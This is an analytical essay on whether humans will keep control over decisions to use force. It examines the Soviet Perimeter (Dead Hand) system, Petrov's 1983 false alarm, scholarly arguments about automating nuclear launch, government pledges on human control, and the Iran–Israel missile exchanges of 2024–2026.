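The claim that humans will keep control of decisions to use force has its best evidence in nuclear weapons, because leaders guard the decision to use them more closely than any other. As far as outsiders know, no government has ever given a machine the authority to launch. The hardest case for the claim is Perimeter, also called Dead Hand. This Soviet system of the 1980s would have taken the launch decision away from leaders if they stopped answering. Russia still has it, and the former officials who described it disagree about whether it removed humans from the decision entirely.

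### How Perimeter worked

Soviet planners feared that American missiles fired from nearby submarines or from Europe would kill the leadership in Moscow before anyone could order retaliation. Perimeter would send the order without them. Horowitz, Scharre and Velez-Green (2019), in *A Stable Nuclear Future*, pieced together how it worked, mostly from interviews with former Soviet officers:

1. Senior officials switch the system on during a crisis. At other times it stays off.
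2. Sensors for light, radiation, ground shocks and air pressure watch for nuclear explosions on Soviet territory.
3. If they detect one, the system checks whether it can still communicate with the General Staff, the military high command.
4. If no order to halt arrives within a set time, somewhere between 15 minutes and an hour, authority to launch passes to duty officers in an underground bunker.
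5. Those officers fire command rockets, which fly over the country and broadcast launch codes to the missiles that are left.

In this version, people acted at the first and last steps, and machines handled everything in between. Once the command rockets were in the air, nobody else had to agree. Ryabikhin (2019) wrote in *Russia's NC3 and Early Warning Systems* that the missiles could launch even if their crews were dead.

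Accounts differ on the fourth step. Valery Yarynich, a former colonel who helped develop Perimeter, told the journalist Nicholas Thompson that authority passed to the bunker at once if the link to the General Staff was dead. If the link still worked and no more explosions followed, the system shut down, on the assumption that someone in Moscow could give the order. The difference matters if the leaders are alive but undecided, because their silence stops the process in Yarynich's version but lets it continue in the other. The number of people in the bunker is also uncertain. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation, summarizing Thompson's reporting, described a single man with a launch button, while other accounts put three officers there.

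A false launch would have required someone to switch the system on, the sensors to mistake something else for a nuclear explosion, and the officers to misjudge what they were told. Even so, a false indication from Dead Hand was one of the three main scenarios in a RAND analysis of how an inadvertent nuclear war could begin.

### What the officials said

Most of what outsiders know about Perimeter comes from interviews that an American defense contractor held during and just after the Soviet collapse. *Soviet Intentions 1965-1985* (Hines, Mishulovich and Shull, 1995) collected them for the Pentagon. Three of the officials interviewed contradict one another.

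Varfolomei Korobushin, a former deputy chief of staff of the missile forces, said in December 1992 that the system was in place and would launch every remaining missile after the leaders were dead, with "no need for anyone to push a button". When the interviewer asked whether an earthquake could set it off, Korobushin said it was switched off and would come on only in a crisis.

Andrian Danilevich, who advised the chiefs of the General Staff on strategy, had said three months earlier that the Soviet Union built command rockets like those the United States already had, which a person had to fire. He told Hines and colleagues that Soviet planners also considered an automatic trigger but rejected it because it could cause an accidental nuclear war.

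Viktor Surikov, a missile engineer, said that he and his staff had designed the automatic trigger and that his superiors had approved it. Marshal Sergei Akhromeev, the chief of the General Staff, then rejected it on the advice of General Korobushin, who later told the Americans that the trigger existed. According to Hines and colleagues, Surikov said that the trigger "was never realized".

The Soviet Union probably built the command rockets and the sensors but left the final decision to officers in the bunker. This fits the accounts of Danilevich and Yarynich, and it fits Surikov's if the design Akhromeev rejected was the one without officers. Korobushin may have meant only that missile crews would have nothing to do. Nobody outside Russia can check this. Thompson told ABC News in 2009 that Perimeter was still in place, on lower alert. According to Ryabikhin, the commander of Russia's missile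 forces confirmed in 2011 that the system existed and was on duty, but its capabilities remain unknown. An unconfirmed claim that it runs on artificial intelligence has circulated for years.

If this reading is right, Perimeter partly supports the control claim. Soviet generals who expected an American first strike had a design for a fully automatic launch system and refused to build it, for the reason a skeptic would predict. But Perimeter also counts against the claim, because the leaders arranged in advance for others to decide whether to launch after machines had determined that the conditions were met.

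Keeping Perimeter off until a crisis is a weaker safeguard than it sounds, because a government that expects war might leave it on for years. Vitalii Kataev, a party defense official who joined Korobushin's interview, said his department regarded the early 1980s as a pre-war period and kept someone on duty every night.

Perimeter's purpose also weakens Singer's argument that leaders are too self-confident to give up the launch decision. The Soviet Union kept the system secret, which makes little sense for a weapon intended to frighten Washington. According to Horowitz and colleagues, the former officers said it was there to reassure Soviet leaders. A leader who received an ambiguous warning could switch it on and wait, knowing that retaliation would follow even if he died. Some leaders also dread the decision. During an exercise in 1972, Leonid Brezhnev trembled when officers asked him to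 push a button, and he asked his defense minister whether it was definitely an exercise, according to the National Security Archive's *Previously Classified Interviews with Former Soviet Officials Reveal U.S. Strategic Intelligence Failure* (2009). Danilevich said that Brezhnev disliked such questions so much that he left most military decisions to the minister. A leader like that could be relieved to hand over the launch decision.

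### The alarm of September 1983

Shortly after midnight on September 26, 1983, Soviet satellites signaled the launch of an American missile, and then four more. A siren sounded in the command center, and a red screen flashed the words for "launch" and "missile strike". The system gave the warning its highest confidence rating. Stanislav Petrov, the lieutenant colonel on duty, later said he put the chance of a real attack at 50-50. He reported a malfunction to his superiors, and he was right, because the satellites had detected sunlight on high clouds rather than rocket engines.

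Horowitz and colleagues point out that the display encouraged the wrong conclusion. The satellites had measured a flash, but the software reported a missile strike to Petrov. If the screen had reported a flash, he would have had more work to do and less reason to panic.

The evidence does not quite support the common claim that Petrov prevented a nuclear war. He could not launch anything, and his report would have gone to commanders who had other sources of information. Korobushin told Hines and colleagues that the Soviet military did not treat an attack as confirmed until ground radars had tracked the missiles, about 14 minutes before the first impact. Transmitting a launch order took 13 seconds, so the leaders could take more than ten minutes to decide. In 1983 the radars would have detected nothing. But if Petrov had reported an attack, frightened leaders would have spent the next quarter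 of an hour preparing to retaliate, at a time when relations with the United States were very bad. Soviet fighters had shot down a South Korean airliner less than four weeks earlier.

The chance that an alarm is real depends on how likely an attack is at the time. Suppose, for illustration, that the satellites produce one such false alarm a year and that the chance of an American attack is 1% a year. About one alarm in a hundred would then be real, and an officer who doubted an alarm would nearly always be right. Now suppose a month-long crisis with a 20% chance of attack. The chance of a false alarm that month would be about one in twelve, so an alarm would be real about 70% of the time. An officer would have good reason to believe it, but would be wrong to do so about 30% of the time. Petrov's case is therefore weak evidence about how a person in the loop would perform in a severe crisis.

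Russia has since given its officers less room to do what Petrov did. According to Ryabikhin, the designers of the satellite system first planned a second channel, in which an operator would judge the images directly. They later dropped it, arguing that experts write and test the algorithm calmly, while an operator has less training and is subject to emotion. The threat level now changes automatically. The operator reports separately that the warning has gone out and may argue that it is a mistake. This weakens a check that people often cite when arguing that nuclear systems are safe, though it does not give a machine launch authority.

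In January 1995 a warning went further up the chain of command, when Russian radars picked up a scientific rocket from Norway and an alert reached the briefcases that the president, the defense minister and the chief of the General Staff use to authorize a launch. According to the Federation of American Scientists' *Strategic Command and Control*, Boris Yeltsin and his advisers watched the rocket on their terminals while Russian forces raised their readiness. The crisis ended after about eight minutes, perhaps two minutes before the deadline for a decision. The political-choice claim held, because people judged the alarm and did not launch, but their own warning system had triggered the time limit they faced.

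Another Soviet program did harm even though it could not launch weapons. From the late 1970s the KGB, the Soviet intelligence service, ran VRYAN, a computer model that compared American and Soviet strength to warn leaders when they would need to strike first. Horowitz and colleagues describe how intelligence officers fed it reports that matched what the leaders already feared, so its results seemed to confirm those fears. VRYAN was an early decision-support system, software that advises a human decision-maker. It does not seem to have convinced everyone. Danilevich recalled great tension in 1983 but no war scare in the General Staff, and he blamed the KGB for exaggerating what it did not understand.

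### Horowitz on why states might or might not automate

Michael Horowitz, an American political scientist who was a senior Pentagon official from 2022 to 2024, gives the fairest recent account of the dispute in *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability* (2026). He concedes that there is not yet enough evidence for even a weak empirical claim about AI and nuclear stability, then sets out the best arguments for each view.

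On the skeptical side, Horowitz argues that militaries want their systems to work. The American military tests new equipment strictly, and it has been slow to adopt AI in critical systems largely because nobody knows how to test it fully. Warning software would be especially hard to trust because no country with such software has ever suffered a nuclear attack, so engineers would have to train it on simulated data. Leaders also dislike limiting their own options. Horowitz cites *Untied Hands* (2025) by Dan Reiter, the political scientist who counted preemptive wars, which argues that states keep their policies flexible to stay out of unwanted wars. A leader who let software launch nuclear weapons would give up that flexibility when it matters most.

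One worry is that if AI makes conventional war much faster, a government may fear losing before it can make a reasoned decision about nuclear weapons. It could then adopt launch on warning, which means firing before the incoming missiles land, or authorize commanders in advance to launch. Neither policy requires AI in the nuclear system, so a promise to keep AI out of it would not prevent them. Overconfidence could do similar damage, because people tend to expect too much of new technology. A government might reduce its watch officers or train them to defer to the software. Horowitz thinks the danger is greatest when enthusiasm is high enough for militaries to field a system that still has serious faults.

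Both arguments rely on the lack of training data, which gives a careful military reason to reject warning software but is also a reason to expect disaster if a careless one adopts it. How reassuring this is depends on how careful all nine nuclear-armed states will be.

Horowitz argues that a state's willingness to automate its nuclear forces depends on its second-strike capability. A state confident that it could retaliate after an attack gains little from risky automation and will probably avoid it. If a state fears losing its weapons or leaders in a first strike, it has more to gain and will accept more risk. This would explain why American officials have sounded unenthusiastic about AI in nuclear command while Russia has shown interest in uncrewed nuclear weapons. Horowitz expects states such as North Korea, and perhaps Pakistan, to be more tempted.

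The Soviet interviews fit this thesis quite well. Korobushin said that his side's main fear was an American first strike, and Perimeter dates from that period. Danilevich said the automatic trigger was rejected partly because the Soviets had mobile missiles and submarines that an enemy practically could not destroy. He added that a tenth of the arsenal would be enough to retaliate. But Surikov said in the same interviews that knowledgeable Soviet leaders did not believe their forces could survive an attack and respond effectively. Since well-placed insiders differed this much about their own country, outsiders will struggle to tell how confident a rival is, which will make the thesis hard to use for prediction.

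The thesis also implies that the United States could make other countries' systems more dangerous without automating its own. Drones and image-recognition software could track the mobile launchers that Russia, China and North Korea rely on. Horowitz doubts that this would soon make a disarming strike possible, because launchers can move while missiles are in flight and seawater makes it hard for underwater drones to report a submarine's position. But these countries will act on their fear of such a strike. Horowitz and colleagues wrote in 2019 that Chinese officials worried more about missing a real attack than about a false alarm, the reverse of the American priority, and that China was investing in AI decision support partly for that reason. The Pentagon has since reported that China is moving part of its force toward launch on warning.

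Singer expects dictators to guard launch authority even more jealously than elected leaders do. Horowitz thinks that may be true at first, but that a dictator also distrusts his own officers, who might refuse an order or turn against him, and software that carries out the order without them gives him more power. Both can be right, because a dictator can keep the decision for himself and automate every step that follows. But that would remove the people who might question a mistaken order, as Petrov questioned a mistaken warning.

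### Singer's other routes to nuclear war

Singer agrees with the skeptics about the launch decision and adds evidence. A study of more than 9,000 AI-related requests for proposals from the Chinese military found none for nuclear decisions. Only 3% of Americans think people should trust information from AI almost all the time, so a president who proposed to let software choose a nuclear strike would probably not stay in office. He thinks experiments in which AI models choose nuclear strikes in simulated crises are a distraction, because no leader would give a model that role.

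Singer then argues that AI makes people more likely to start a nuclear war, for three reasons. The first is arms racing. Germany challenged the British navy before 1914 while building about 59% as many new capital ships, and China deters the United States with about 16% as many warheads. Leaders don't expect to be safe with 16% of a rival's AI, because many of them believe that the leader in AI will win everything and that those who fall behind may never catch up. This describes the mood in several capitals well, but frightened governments have often armed without fighting, and Singer does not show how the fear would lead to war.

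The second reason is misperception. American and Pakistani leaders have already reacted to and shared AI-generated images online. Governments can count missiles but can't easily measure a rival's AI, which could lead to mistakes like the "missile gap" of the 1950s, when Americans wrongly believed that the Soviet Union was far ahead. Singer also fears that leaders will overrate the attacker's advantage, as they did before 1914.

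The third is the shorter warning time that glide weapons leave, though Singer's figure of less than ten minutes needs some explanation. A glide weapon takes off on an ordinary rocket, which satellites can see, so the first warning need not come any later. Its low, winding path delays the radar confirmation that Korobushin described and hides the target. Leaders would still have about half an hour after a long-range launch, but they would spend more of it knowing only that something was coming. A country without good satellites would have much less time.

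All three routes lead to an inadvertent war and leave the control claim intact.

### What governments have promised

The main public commitments on AI and nuclear launch are narrower than summaries of them suggest.

| Commitment | What it covers | Standing in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| US Nuclear Posture Review, October 2022 | A human in the loop for all actions critical to informing and carrying out a president's decision to start or stop using nuclear weapons | Policy of the Biden administration, which a later president can replace |
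| Section 1638 of the US defense act for fiscal 2025, December 2024 | AI should not compromise nuclear safeguards, including the principle that carrying out a president's decision takes positive human action | A statement of policy in federal law, which Congress can change |
| Biden–Xi statement, November 2024 | Human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons | A statement by two leaders, not a treaty; Biden left office in January 2025 |

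Horowitz still cited the posture review in the spring of 2026, and in June Singer listed section 1638 and the agreement with Xi among the "laws and agreements prohibiting fully autonomous nuclear decisions". That overstates both, since the section sets out a principle without creating an offense, and Biden and Xi only affirmed the need for human control. Britain and France have made a pledge similar to the American one. Horowitz lists the United States, Britain, France and China as having ruled out AI in key nuclear decisions. His list leaves out Russia, India, Pakistan, Israel and North Korea, which include the states he considers most likely to be tempted to use it.

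In the version of Perimeter with officers in a bunker, a human decides to launch, so the system seems compatible with what Biden and Xi affirmed. It would not meet the standard in the American posture review, which refers to decisions by the president. The review is also the only one of the three that clearly covers "informing" the decision, so it applies to the warning systems that misled Petrov's computers. It still allows AI in warning as long as a person stays in the loop.

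Russia has loosened its conditions for using nuclear weapons, which is worrying. Ryabikhin quotes the 2014 doctrine, which reserved them for a response to weapons of mass destruction or to a conventional attack that threatened the state's existence. In November 2024, Vladimir Putin approved a version that also allows nuclear use on reliable information that aircraft, missiles or drones are crossing the border in a massive attack. Software that launched several hundred drones at once could meet that condition even if no one on the attacking side had thought about nuclear weapons. Ukraine has since sent hundreds of drones into Russia in a single night, and Putin has not responded with nuclear weapons, which supports the skeptics' view of leaders. People also made both the threat and the reply in 2025, when Dmitry Medvedev, a former Russian president, alluded to Dead Hand in an online quarrel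 with Donald Trump, and Trump said he had ordered two nuclear submarines to move.

### The Poseidon torpedo

Horowitz argues that most countries won't put nuclear weapons on uncrewed vehicles if they think this would reduce their control. He makes an exception for Russia, which he calls "admittedly a large caveat". In 2018 Putin announced an uncrewed underwater vehicle, now called Poseidon, that would carry a very large nuclear weapon. It is closer to a torpedo than to a submarine. In theory Russia could leave it near an enemy's coast for years. Horowitz notes that outsiders dispute how close it is to deployment and whether it exists at all. In October 2025 Putin said that Russia had launched one from a submarine and started its nuclear engine.

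How much Poseidon weakens the claim that humans control nuclear launch depends on how Russia would use it. If it stays aboard a submarine until the president orders an attack, it is an ordinary nuclear weapon that travels slowly. At 100 km an hour, it would take about four days to travel 10,000 km. Russia could use it to retaliate despite missile defenses, but it would be too slow for a flash war.

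If Russia left the underwater vehicle on patrol, communicating with it would be difficult. Radio waves hardly penetrate seawater, so a deep vehicle can receive little more than short, slow messages and can't easily answer. Russia would need either a reliable way to send the order to attack or a vehicle that could attack under conditions set beforehand, such as the loss of contact with Moscow. The second option would be like Perimeter without the human officers. There is no public evidence that Russia has chosen it, and Russian commanders have the same reasons as others to fear losing a nuclear weapon. But the design allows it, and the Soviet Union considered similar arrangements when it built Perimeter.

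The United States made the opposite choice for its new bomber, the B-21. In 2016 the general responsible for the Air Force's nuclear bombers said that it would have a crew, and that he liked "the man in the loop", particularly for nuclear missions. Russian sources have speculated about an uncrewed nuclear bomber after 2040. We would expect this contrast if Horowitz's thesis is right, but Russia's desire for prestige and fear of American missile defenses would also explain it.

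### Promises that nobody can check

Inspectors can count missiles, but they can't tell from outside whether a person or a program gives the order to fire. Even access to the software would prove little, since its owner could change it the next day. A rival therefore has to decide how far to trust a government's claim that a person controls launch, and it will probably trust that claim less in a crisis.

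The same obstacle weakens threats. A government might want to deter an attack by announcing that its missiles will launch automatically in response, but it couldn't prove this either. Horowitz and colleagues compare the situation to a game of chicken in which a driver tears out the steering wheel but can't throw it out of the window for the other driver to see, and so loses control of the car and gains nothing. This is a good argument for the skeptics, because it removes one of the main reasons a calculating government might have to automate.

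An earlier agreement suggests that a promise may be worth keeping even if nobody can verify it. After the Cold War, the United States and Russia agreed to stop aiming missiles at each other. Neither could check that the other had complied, and each could reportedly retarget its missiles in about ten seconds. The American change still had some value, because a missile launched by accident would have landed in the ocean. Although both governments kept their word, the Russian change gave no such protection, because the software reportedly returned Russian missiles to their wartime targets if they launched without a flight plan.

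A promise about human control would be useful in similar details, mostly within the country that makes it. An officer can cite it when a contractor proposes to automate a step, and a legislature can ask whether the military has kept it. The Federation of American Scientists' *Converging Risks* (2026) recommends independent review, audit logs and tests of how operators behave for AI systems close to nuclear weapons. A country can do all of this without a rival's permission, and these measures would reduce its own false alarms whether or not the rival did the same.

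Horowitz also suggests an agreement on incidents with autonomous systems, modeled on the 1972 accord under which American and Soviet ships avoided dangerous maneuvers. Each side would tell the other about deployments and accidents. He thinks it would work best in peacetime. He warns that states may be reluctant to reveal how their systems work, and that those least sure of their second strike will be least willing to give up automatic launch. The United States gives up almost nothing by pledging human control, since it had no wish to automate launch. But North Korea, with a small arsenal and a leader who fears a first strike aimed at him, would be giving up something it might want.

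## The missile exchanges between Iran and Israel in 2024 and 2025

Iran and Israel made four attacks on each other's territory in 2024 and fought a twelve-day war in June 2025. Hundreds of missiles and drones met heavily automated defenses, yet governments took between five days and eight months to make each next move. The exchanges mainly test the political-choice claim. They support it as an account of how wars begin, but governments still chose both of the wars Iran has fought since 2024.

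The table gives the sequence. The figures for June 2025 are estimates by the governments involved.

| Attack | Weapons | Warning | Intercepted | Harm | Days until the next direct attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Iran on Israel, April 13–14, 2024 | About 170 drones, 30 cruise missiles, 120 ballistic missiles | About three days, by Iran's account | All drones and cruise missiles; about 85% of the ballistic missiles that worked | One child badly hurt; minor damage at two air bases | 5 |
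| Israel on Iran, April 19, 2024 | A few air-launched missiles, small drones | None to Iran that either side has admitted | Three small drones, by Iran's account | One air defense radar | 165 |
| Iran on Israel, October 1, 2024 | About 180 ballistic missiles | Little or none | "The majority", by Israel's account | One Palestinian killed, two Israelis lightly hurt; damage at air bases | 25 |
| Israel on Iran, October 26, 2024 | About 100 aircraft | Reportedly an outline of the targets, hours ahead | No aircraft lost | Four soldiers killed, by Iran's account; air defenses and missile factories | 230 |
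| War of June 13–24, 2025 | Israeli airstrikes; about 550 ballistic missiles and 1,000 drones from Iran | None | About 86% of the ballistic missiles | More than 1,000 dead in Iran, about 30 in Israel | 249 |
| Iran on Al Udeid, an American air base in Qatar, June 23, 2025 | 14 ballistic missiles | Hours | 13 of 14 | One communications dome; nobody hurt | Ceasefire the next day |

### Four attacks in 2024

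On April 1, 2024, Israel bombed a building next to Iran's embassy in Damascus and killed seven officers of the Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps (IRGC), the force that runs Iran's missiles. Uzi Rubin, who founded Israel's Arrow missile defense program, wrote in the BESA Center's *Operation "True Promise"* (2024) that the plan had reportedly gone through Israel's full approval process, which included a forecast that Iran's response would be limited. The exchange therefore began after a government carefully considered a strike and misjudged the response.

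Iran replied 12 days later. Rubin estimated that from 1,200 km away Iran's drones needed about eight hours to reach Israel, its cruise missiles two and a half hours and its ballistic missiles 12 minutes. Iran launched the slowest weapons first so that everything would arrive at about the same time and overwhelm the defenses.

The plan failed. Israel and its partners shot down every drone and cruise missile before it reached Israeli airspace, mainly with fighter jets, and about half the ballistic missiles failed on their own. Krzyzaniak (2024), in *Iran's Missile Attack Against Israel*, counted about nine ballistic missiles that hit two air bases. Israel's military said it intercepted 99% of the weapons, a figure that seems to include those that malfunctioned. Rubin estimated that 80–86% of the working ballistic missiles were intercepted, though his own figures give a low end of 84%.

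*Israel's Iran Attack Carefully Calibrated after Internal Splits, US Pressure* (2024), a Reuters report published by Asharq Al-Awsat, describes how two members of Israel's war cabinet, both former heads of the armed forces, wanted to hit back while Iran's attack was still going on. They agreed to wait after a call with President Biden. The cabinet ruled out striking Iran's nuclear sites and approved a smaller strike for the Monday night, but called it off at the last minute and later postponed it again.

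On April 19, Israeli jets outside Iranian airspace fired a few missiles at a radar that helped guard the Natanz nuclear site. After one missile hit the radar, Israel destroyed a second in flight to avoid doing more damage, according to Ynet's *Israel restrained extensive strike on Iran to avoid war, report says*, a summary of New York Times reporting. A Western source thought the second missile might have malfunctioned instead.

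The October attack was more dangerous. Israel killed the Hamas leader Ismail Haniyeh in Tehran on July 31, then the Hezbollah leader Hassan Nasrallah and an IRGC general in Beirut on September 27. Iran waited 62 days after the first strike and four after the second. On October 1 it fired about 180 ballistic missiles, without slow drones that would have given earlier warning. *Iran's Second Missile Attack on Israel* (Krzyzaniak, 2024) found that the whole operation took less than 45 minutes and that Iran gave little or no notice.

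More missiles got through than in April. *Satellite images show dozens of Iranian missiles struck near Israeli air base* (OPB, 2024) reported that researchers had identified more than 30 impact points at Nevatim air base, equal to a sixth of the missiles Iran had fired. The defenders may have chosen not to intercept some of these. In *IRGC improves performance for second long-range attack on Israel*, Binnie (2024) concluded that the defenders had stopped a much lower share than in April, but dismissed Iran's claim that 90% of its missiles had reached their targets. One missile hit a school in Gedera, about 5 km from the nearest air base.

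Israel took 25 days to retaliate, while the United States pressed it to avoid nuclear and oil sites. On October 26, about 100 aircraft attacked in three waves. PISM's *Israel Strikes Iran in Retaliation* describes jets firing missiles from over Iraq, probably at Iran's Russian-made S-300 air defenses first. The strikes also hit mixers that Iran uses to make solid missile fuel. The Institute for the Study of War thought the mixers could take a year or more to replace.

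### How to hit a country without starting a war

Commentators called several of these attacks "calibrated", meaning the attacker chose how much harm to do and tried to make that choice clear to the other side. Governments did this through advance notice, their choice of targets and their public statements afterward.

Officials disagree about whether Iran gave warning before the April attack. Its foreign minister said that Iran had given neighboring countries and the United States 72 hours' notice. Mason, Rasheed and Nakhoul (2024), in *Iran says it gave warning before attacking Israel*, report that Turkish, Jordanian and Iraqi officials confirmed a warning days ahead, while an American official called the claim "absolutely not true". The American official did confirm that Iran had sent a message through Switzerland during the attack, suggesting that it would be finished afterward. Iraq, Jordan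 and Turkey had less reason to misrepresent what happened than Iran or the United States did. Iran therefore probably did warn its neighbors, and American officials probably heard some of it from them.

The warning also helped protect civilian flights. Iraqi officials learned the timing hours ahead and closed their airspace. Iran had left Tehran's airport open in January 2020, when one of its own air defense crews shot down a Ukrainian airliner.

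Public statements also made it easier for both sides to stop. According to the International Crisis Group, Iran's chief of staff announced the day after the April attack that "our operations are over and we have no intention to continue them". When Israel hit the radar five days later, Israeli officials said almost nothing, and Iranian officials blamed "infiltrators" with small quadcopters. Ali Vaez of the International Crisis Group, quoted in The Iran Primer's *Limited Strike by Israel, Muted Response from Iran* (2024), argued that a limited strike allowed Iran "to absorb the attack without the need to retaliate".

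Such arrangements are fragile. Israel's national security minister, Itamar Ben Gvir, who had wanted an overwhelming response, reacted with a one-word post that translates as "weak". The leader of the opposition complained that Ben Gvir had shamed Israel "from Tehran to Washington". The post came close to confirming that Israel had carried out the strike, but Iran ignored it.

The skeptics' strongest evidence is a threat that Iran did not carry out. On April 14, 2024, the IRGC's commander promised that Iran would answer any future Israeli attack on its interests, assets, officials or citizens with a counterattack from its own soil. Israel attacked an Iranian air base on April 19, and Iran did not retaliate. An automatic system applying the commander's rule would have launched a counterattack. Iran's government chose to pretend that the rule did not apply, which was possible because people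 were still interpreting it.

### Whether Iran meant to do harm in April

How much credit Iran deserves for restraint depends on what it expected its missiles to do. Ian Bremmer, the political scientist who founded GZERO Media, argued in its *Iran’s attack on Israel, explained* that the low damage was mostly by design. Iran had announced the attack, sent slow drones visible from a thousand miles away, and aimed only at military sites.

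The American military analysts Brian Carter and Frederick Kagan read the same evidence differently. In *Iran’s Attempt to Hit Israel with a Russian-Style Strike Package Failed...for Now*, they wrote that the attack "was designed to succeed, not to fail". Iran had copied a method that Russia used against Ukraine, in which drones and cruise missiles keep the defenses busy while ballistic missiles get through. On this view, the slow drones were part of the plan. Carter and Kagan think Iran expected Israel to stop a larger share of ballistic missiles than Ukraine, which was stopping about 16% in large Russian strikes, but not more than 90%.

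Rubin agrees that the attack was not a face-saving gesture. Based on Iranian announcements, he estimates that commanders expected about half their weapons to get through, and he says the aim was to fatally damage two air bases. Iranian officials had reason to exaggerate their confidence afterward, so the estimate is weaker evidence than how Iran organized the launches.

In CSIS's *The Iran-Israel Air Conflict, One Week In*, Shaan Shaikh answers "Somewhat" when asked whether Iran meant to limit casualties. He recalls that after Iran attacked American troops in January 2020, news reports spread the mistaken idea that it had deliberately missed them. More than 100 soldiers turned out to have brain injuries, and Shaikh thinks it a miracle that nobody died.

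The two readings overlap more than their tone suggests. Carter and Kagan also believe that Iran wanted to stay below the level of damage that would provoke a massive Israeli response. A government can warn of an attack, choose military targets and still hope to wreck an air base. Iran probably wanted a visible success and accepted a real chance of killing people. If so, its missiles' poor reliability and Israel's defenses did much to limit the damage.

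Suppose, for illustration, that each ballistic missile that lands has a 2% chance of killing enough people to make a limited reply politically impossible. With nine landing, the chance that at least one does so is 17%. If half of the 120 had landed, as Rubin thinks Iran expected, it would have been 70%. For the 30 or more that hit Nevatim in October, it is about 45%. These attacks killed no Israelis, so Israel's leaders never had to decide how to respond to an attack that killed many people.

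*Israel scaled back planned attack on Iran to avoid war* (Australian Financial Review, 2024) reports that three Israeli officials, speaking anonymously, said Israel had dropped a much wider attack because of pressure from allies and because the defenses had stopped most of Iran's assault. The officials had a motive to present restraint as a product of strength, but Biden had made the same argument to Netanyahu on the night of the assault, telling him to "take the win". That argument would have been hard to make if Iran had destroyed an air base.

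Automated defense therefore helped prevent escalation, an effect the flash war literature rarely discusses. Shaikh argues that missile defense reduces the pressure on leaders "to respond immediately or excessively". The exchanges also give the tactical claim some support. In April, commanders at a shared operations center in Qatar coordinated the partners' air forces, which helped them avoid the kind of mistake Patriot crews made in 2003.

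### Hours for drones, minutes for missiles

Neither side in any of these exchanges had autonomous weapons waiting near the other's with permission to fire. Iran's drones flew to targets that people had chosen beforehand, and pilots launched most of Israel's weapons. The exchanges are therefore evidence only about the last of the five steps to a flash war, when leaders decide whether to fight on.

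This case also differs from the drones over the strait because of distance. Iran and Israel are about 1,000 km apart at their nearest points. In April 2024 the first drones had to fly for most of the night, and Israel's cabinet could debate its reply before the main attack arrived.

Even so, an eight-hour drone flight may have given Israel only three hours of usable warning. Its military told the public about the drones at around 11:30 p.m., roughly five hours after Rubin thinks Iran launched them. He suggests that the military may have delayed the announcement, or that radars may not have detected the low-flying drones until then.

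In October 2024, Iran's missiles took about 12 minutes to reach Israel, but Israel took 25 days to respond. Israel could wait without losing its ability to strike back because the missiles were too inaccurate, or their warheads too small, to destroy its aircraft or close its bases. The swarms in Altmann and Sauer's scenario would risk being destroyed if they waited. If Iran had been able to destroy most of the F-35s at Nevatim on the ground, Israel's commanders would have had a strong reason to get them into the air and perhaps to use them.

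### June 2025

The four attacks of 2024 did not escalate uncontrollably into war. On October 26, Iran spoke of "limited damage," and it did not retaliate. Israeli officials hoped their strikes would end the exchange of fire, according to a Wall Street Journal report carried by To Vima (2024). In the essay CNAS introduced that month, Lin-Greenberg had argued that rivals can step back in this way if each can claim success.

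Israel attacked Iran eight months later, on June 13, 2025. It struck nuclear and military sites and killed several of Iran's most senior commanders, including the head of the IRGC's missile force. Netanyahu said he had ordered preparations in November 2024. He said the attack was meant to keep Iran from building a nuclear weapon, which makes this a preventive war by his own account.

Israel's restrained strikes in October 2024 made its June 2025 attack easier. Iran International's *Israel says 2024 attacks on Iran paved way for June conflict* (2025) reported the Israeli military's view that the October strikes had given it the operational edge in June. They had reportedly destroyed Iran's remaining S-300 air defense systems. Israel had limited the harm it did in October while removing much of what would have protected Iran from a larger attack. A strike can be designed to avoid an immediate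 war and still make a later one more attractive.

Iran's failures may have had a similar effect. Krzyzaniak warned after the October 1 attack that Iran's leaders might become more interested in nuclear weapons because their conventional missiles had twice done little damage. Israel had grounds to fear this whether or not it was happening. It also had new evidence that it could survive Iran's retaliation, so the good defenses that had made restraint easier in April 2024 made war look less risky by June 2025.

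On June 22 American bombers dropped 14 very large bombs on two of Iran's nuclear sites, while a submarine fired cruise missiles at a third. Iran's reply the next day appeared calibrated. It fired 14 missiles at Al Udeid in Qatar, the largest American base in the region, and said it had matched the number of American bombs. It gave notice beforehand, and the United States had already moved most of its aircraft away. President Donald Trump publicly thanked Iran for the warning and announced a ceasefire within hours.

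General Dan Caine, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, said that about 44 American soldiers had stayed at Al Udeid to operate the Patriot batteries, and that they had about two minutes to succeed or fail. Their interceptors and Qatar's stopped all but one of the missiles. Nobody had to decide in those two minutes whether the United States should go on fighting Iran, because the two governments had largely settled that question through Iran's warning before the attack.

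The ceasefire nearly collapsed on its first morning. Israel accused Iran of firing missiles after the deadline and sent jets to retaliate. Trump publicly demanded that Israel bring its pilots home, and after a call with him Netanyahu canceled most of the strike, although Israel still hit one radar near Tehran. Israel could recall its pilots, but it might not have been able to recall a swarm that had already begun to return fire.

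### The war of 2026

The next war also began with an order. On February 28, 2026, the United States and Israel attacked Iran while the United States was still negotiating with it over its nuclear program. The United States had already carried out its largest military buildup in the region since 2003, and Netanyahu had lobbied Trump for a joint attack. Trump gave the order about ten hours before the American military announced the first strikes, which killed Iran's supreme leader, Ali Khamenei. AI helped both sides find targets, but Singer notes that nobody has linked the decision to fight to any of the dangers that researchers on AI and nuclear war worry about.

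Shaikh had concluded in April 2024 that "countries do not just stumble into war", because leaders escalate willingly. Both wars support this conclusion. He added that leaders then create pressures they cannot easily undo, and the events of 2026 support that too. Price (2026), in *As U.S. goals shift after 6 months of Iran war*, recalled that Trump had first forecast a war of four to five weeks. After six months, no end was in sight. Blainey found the same misjudgment in earlier wars.

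The opening attacks of 2025 and 2026 are also a problem for the control claim, because both killed people who would have ordered a reply. In 2026 Iran followed a decentralized strategy, designed to let units keep fighting if they lost contact with Tehran. It attacked American bases and several Gulf states, and the United Arab Emirates, Saudi Arabia, Kuwait and Bahrain then attacked Iran. Outsiders can't easily tell which of Iran's strikes its surviving leaders ordered individually. Iran gave this latitude to officers rather than machines, but it did so for the same reason the Soviet Union built its Perimeter system, which was to be able to retaliate even if its leaders were killed or cut off. Other governments that saw what happened to Khamenei may decide they need similar arrangements.

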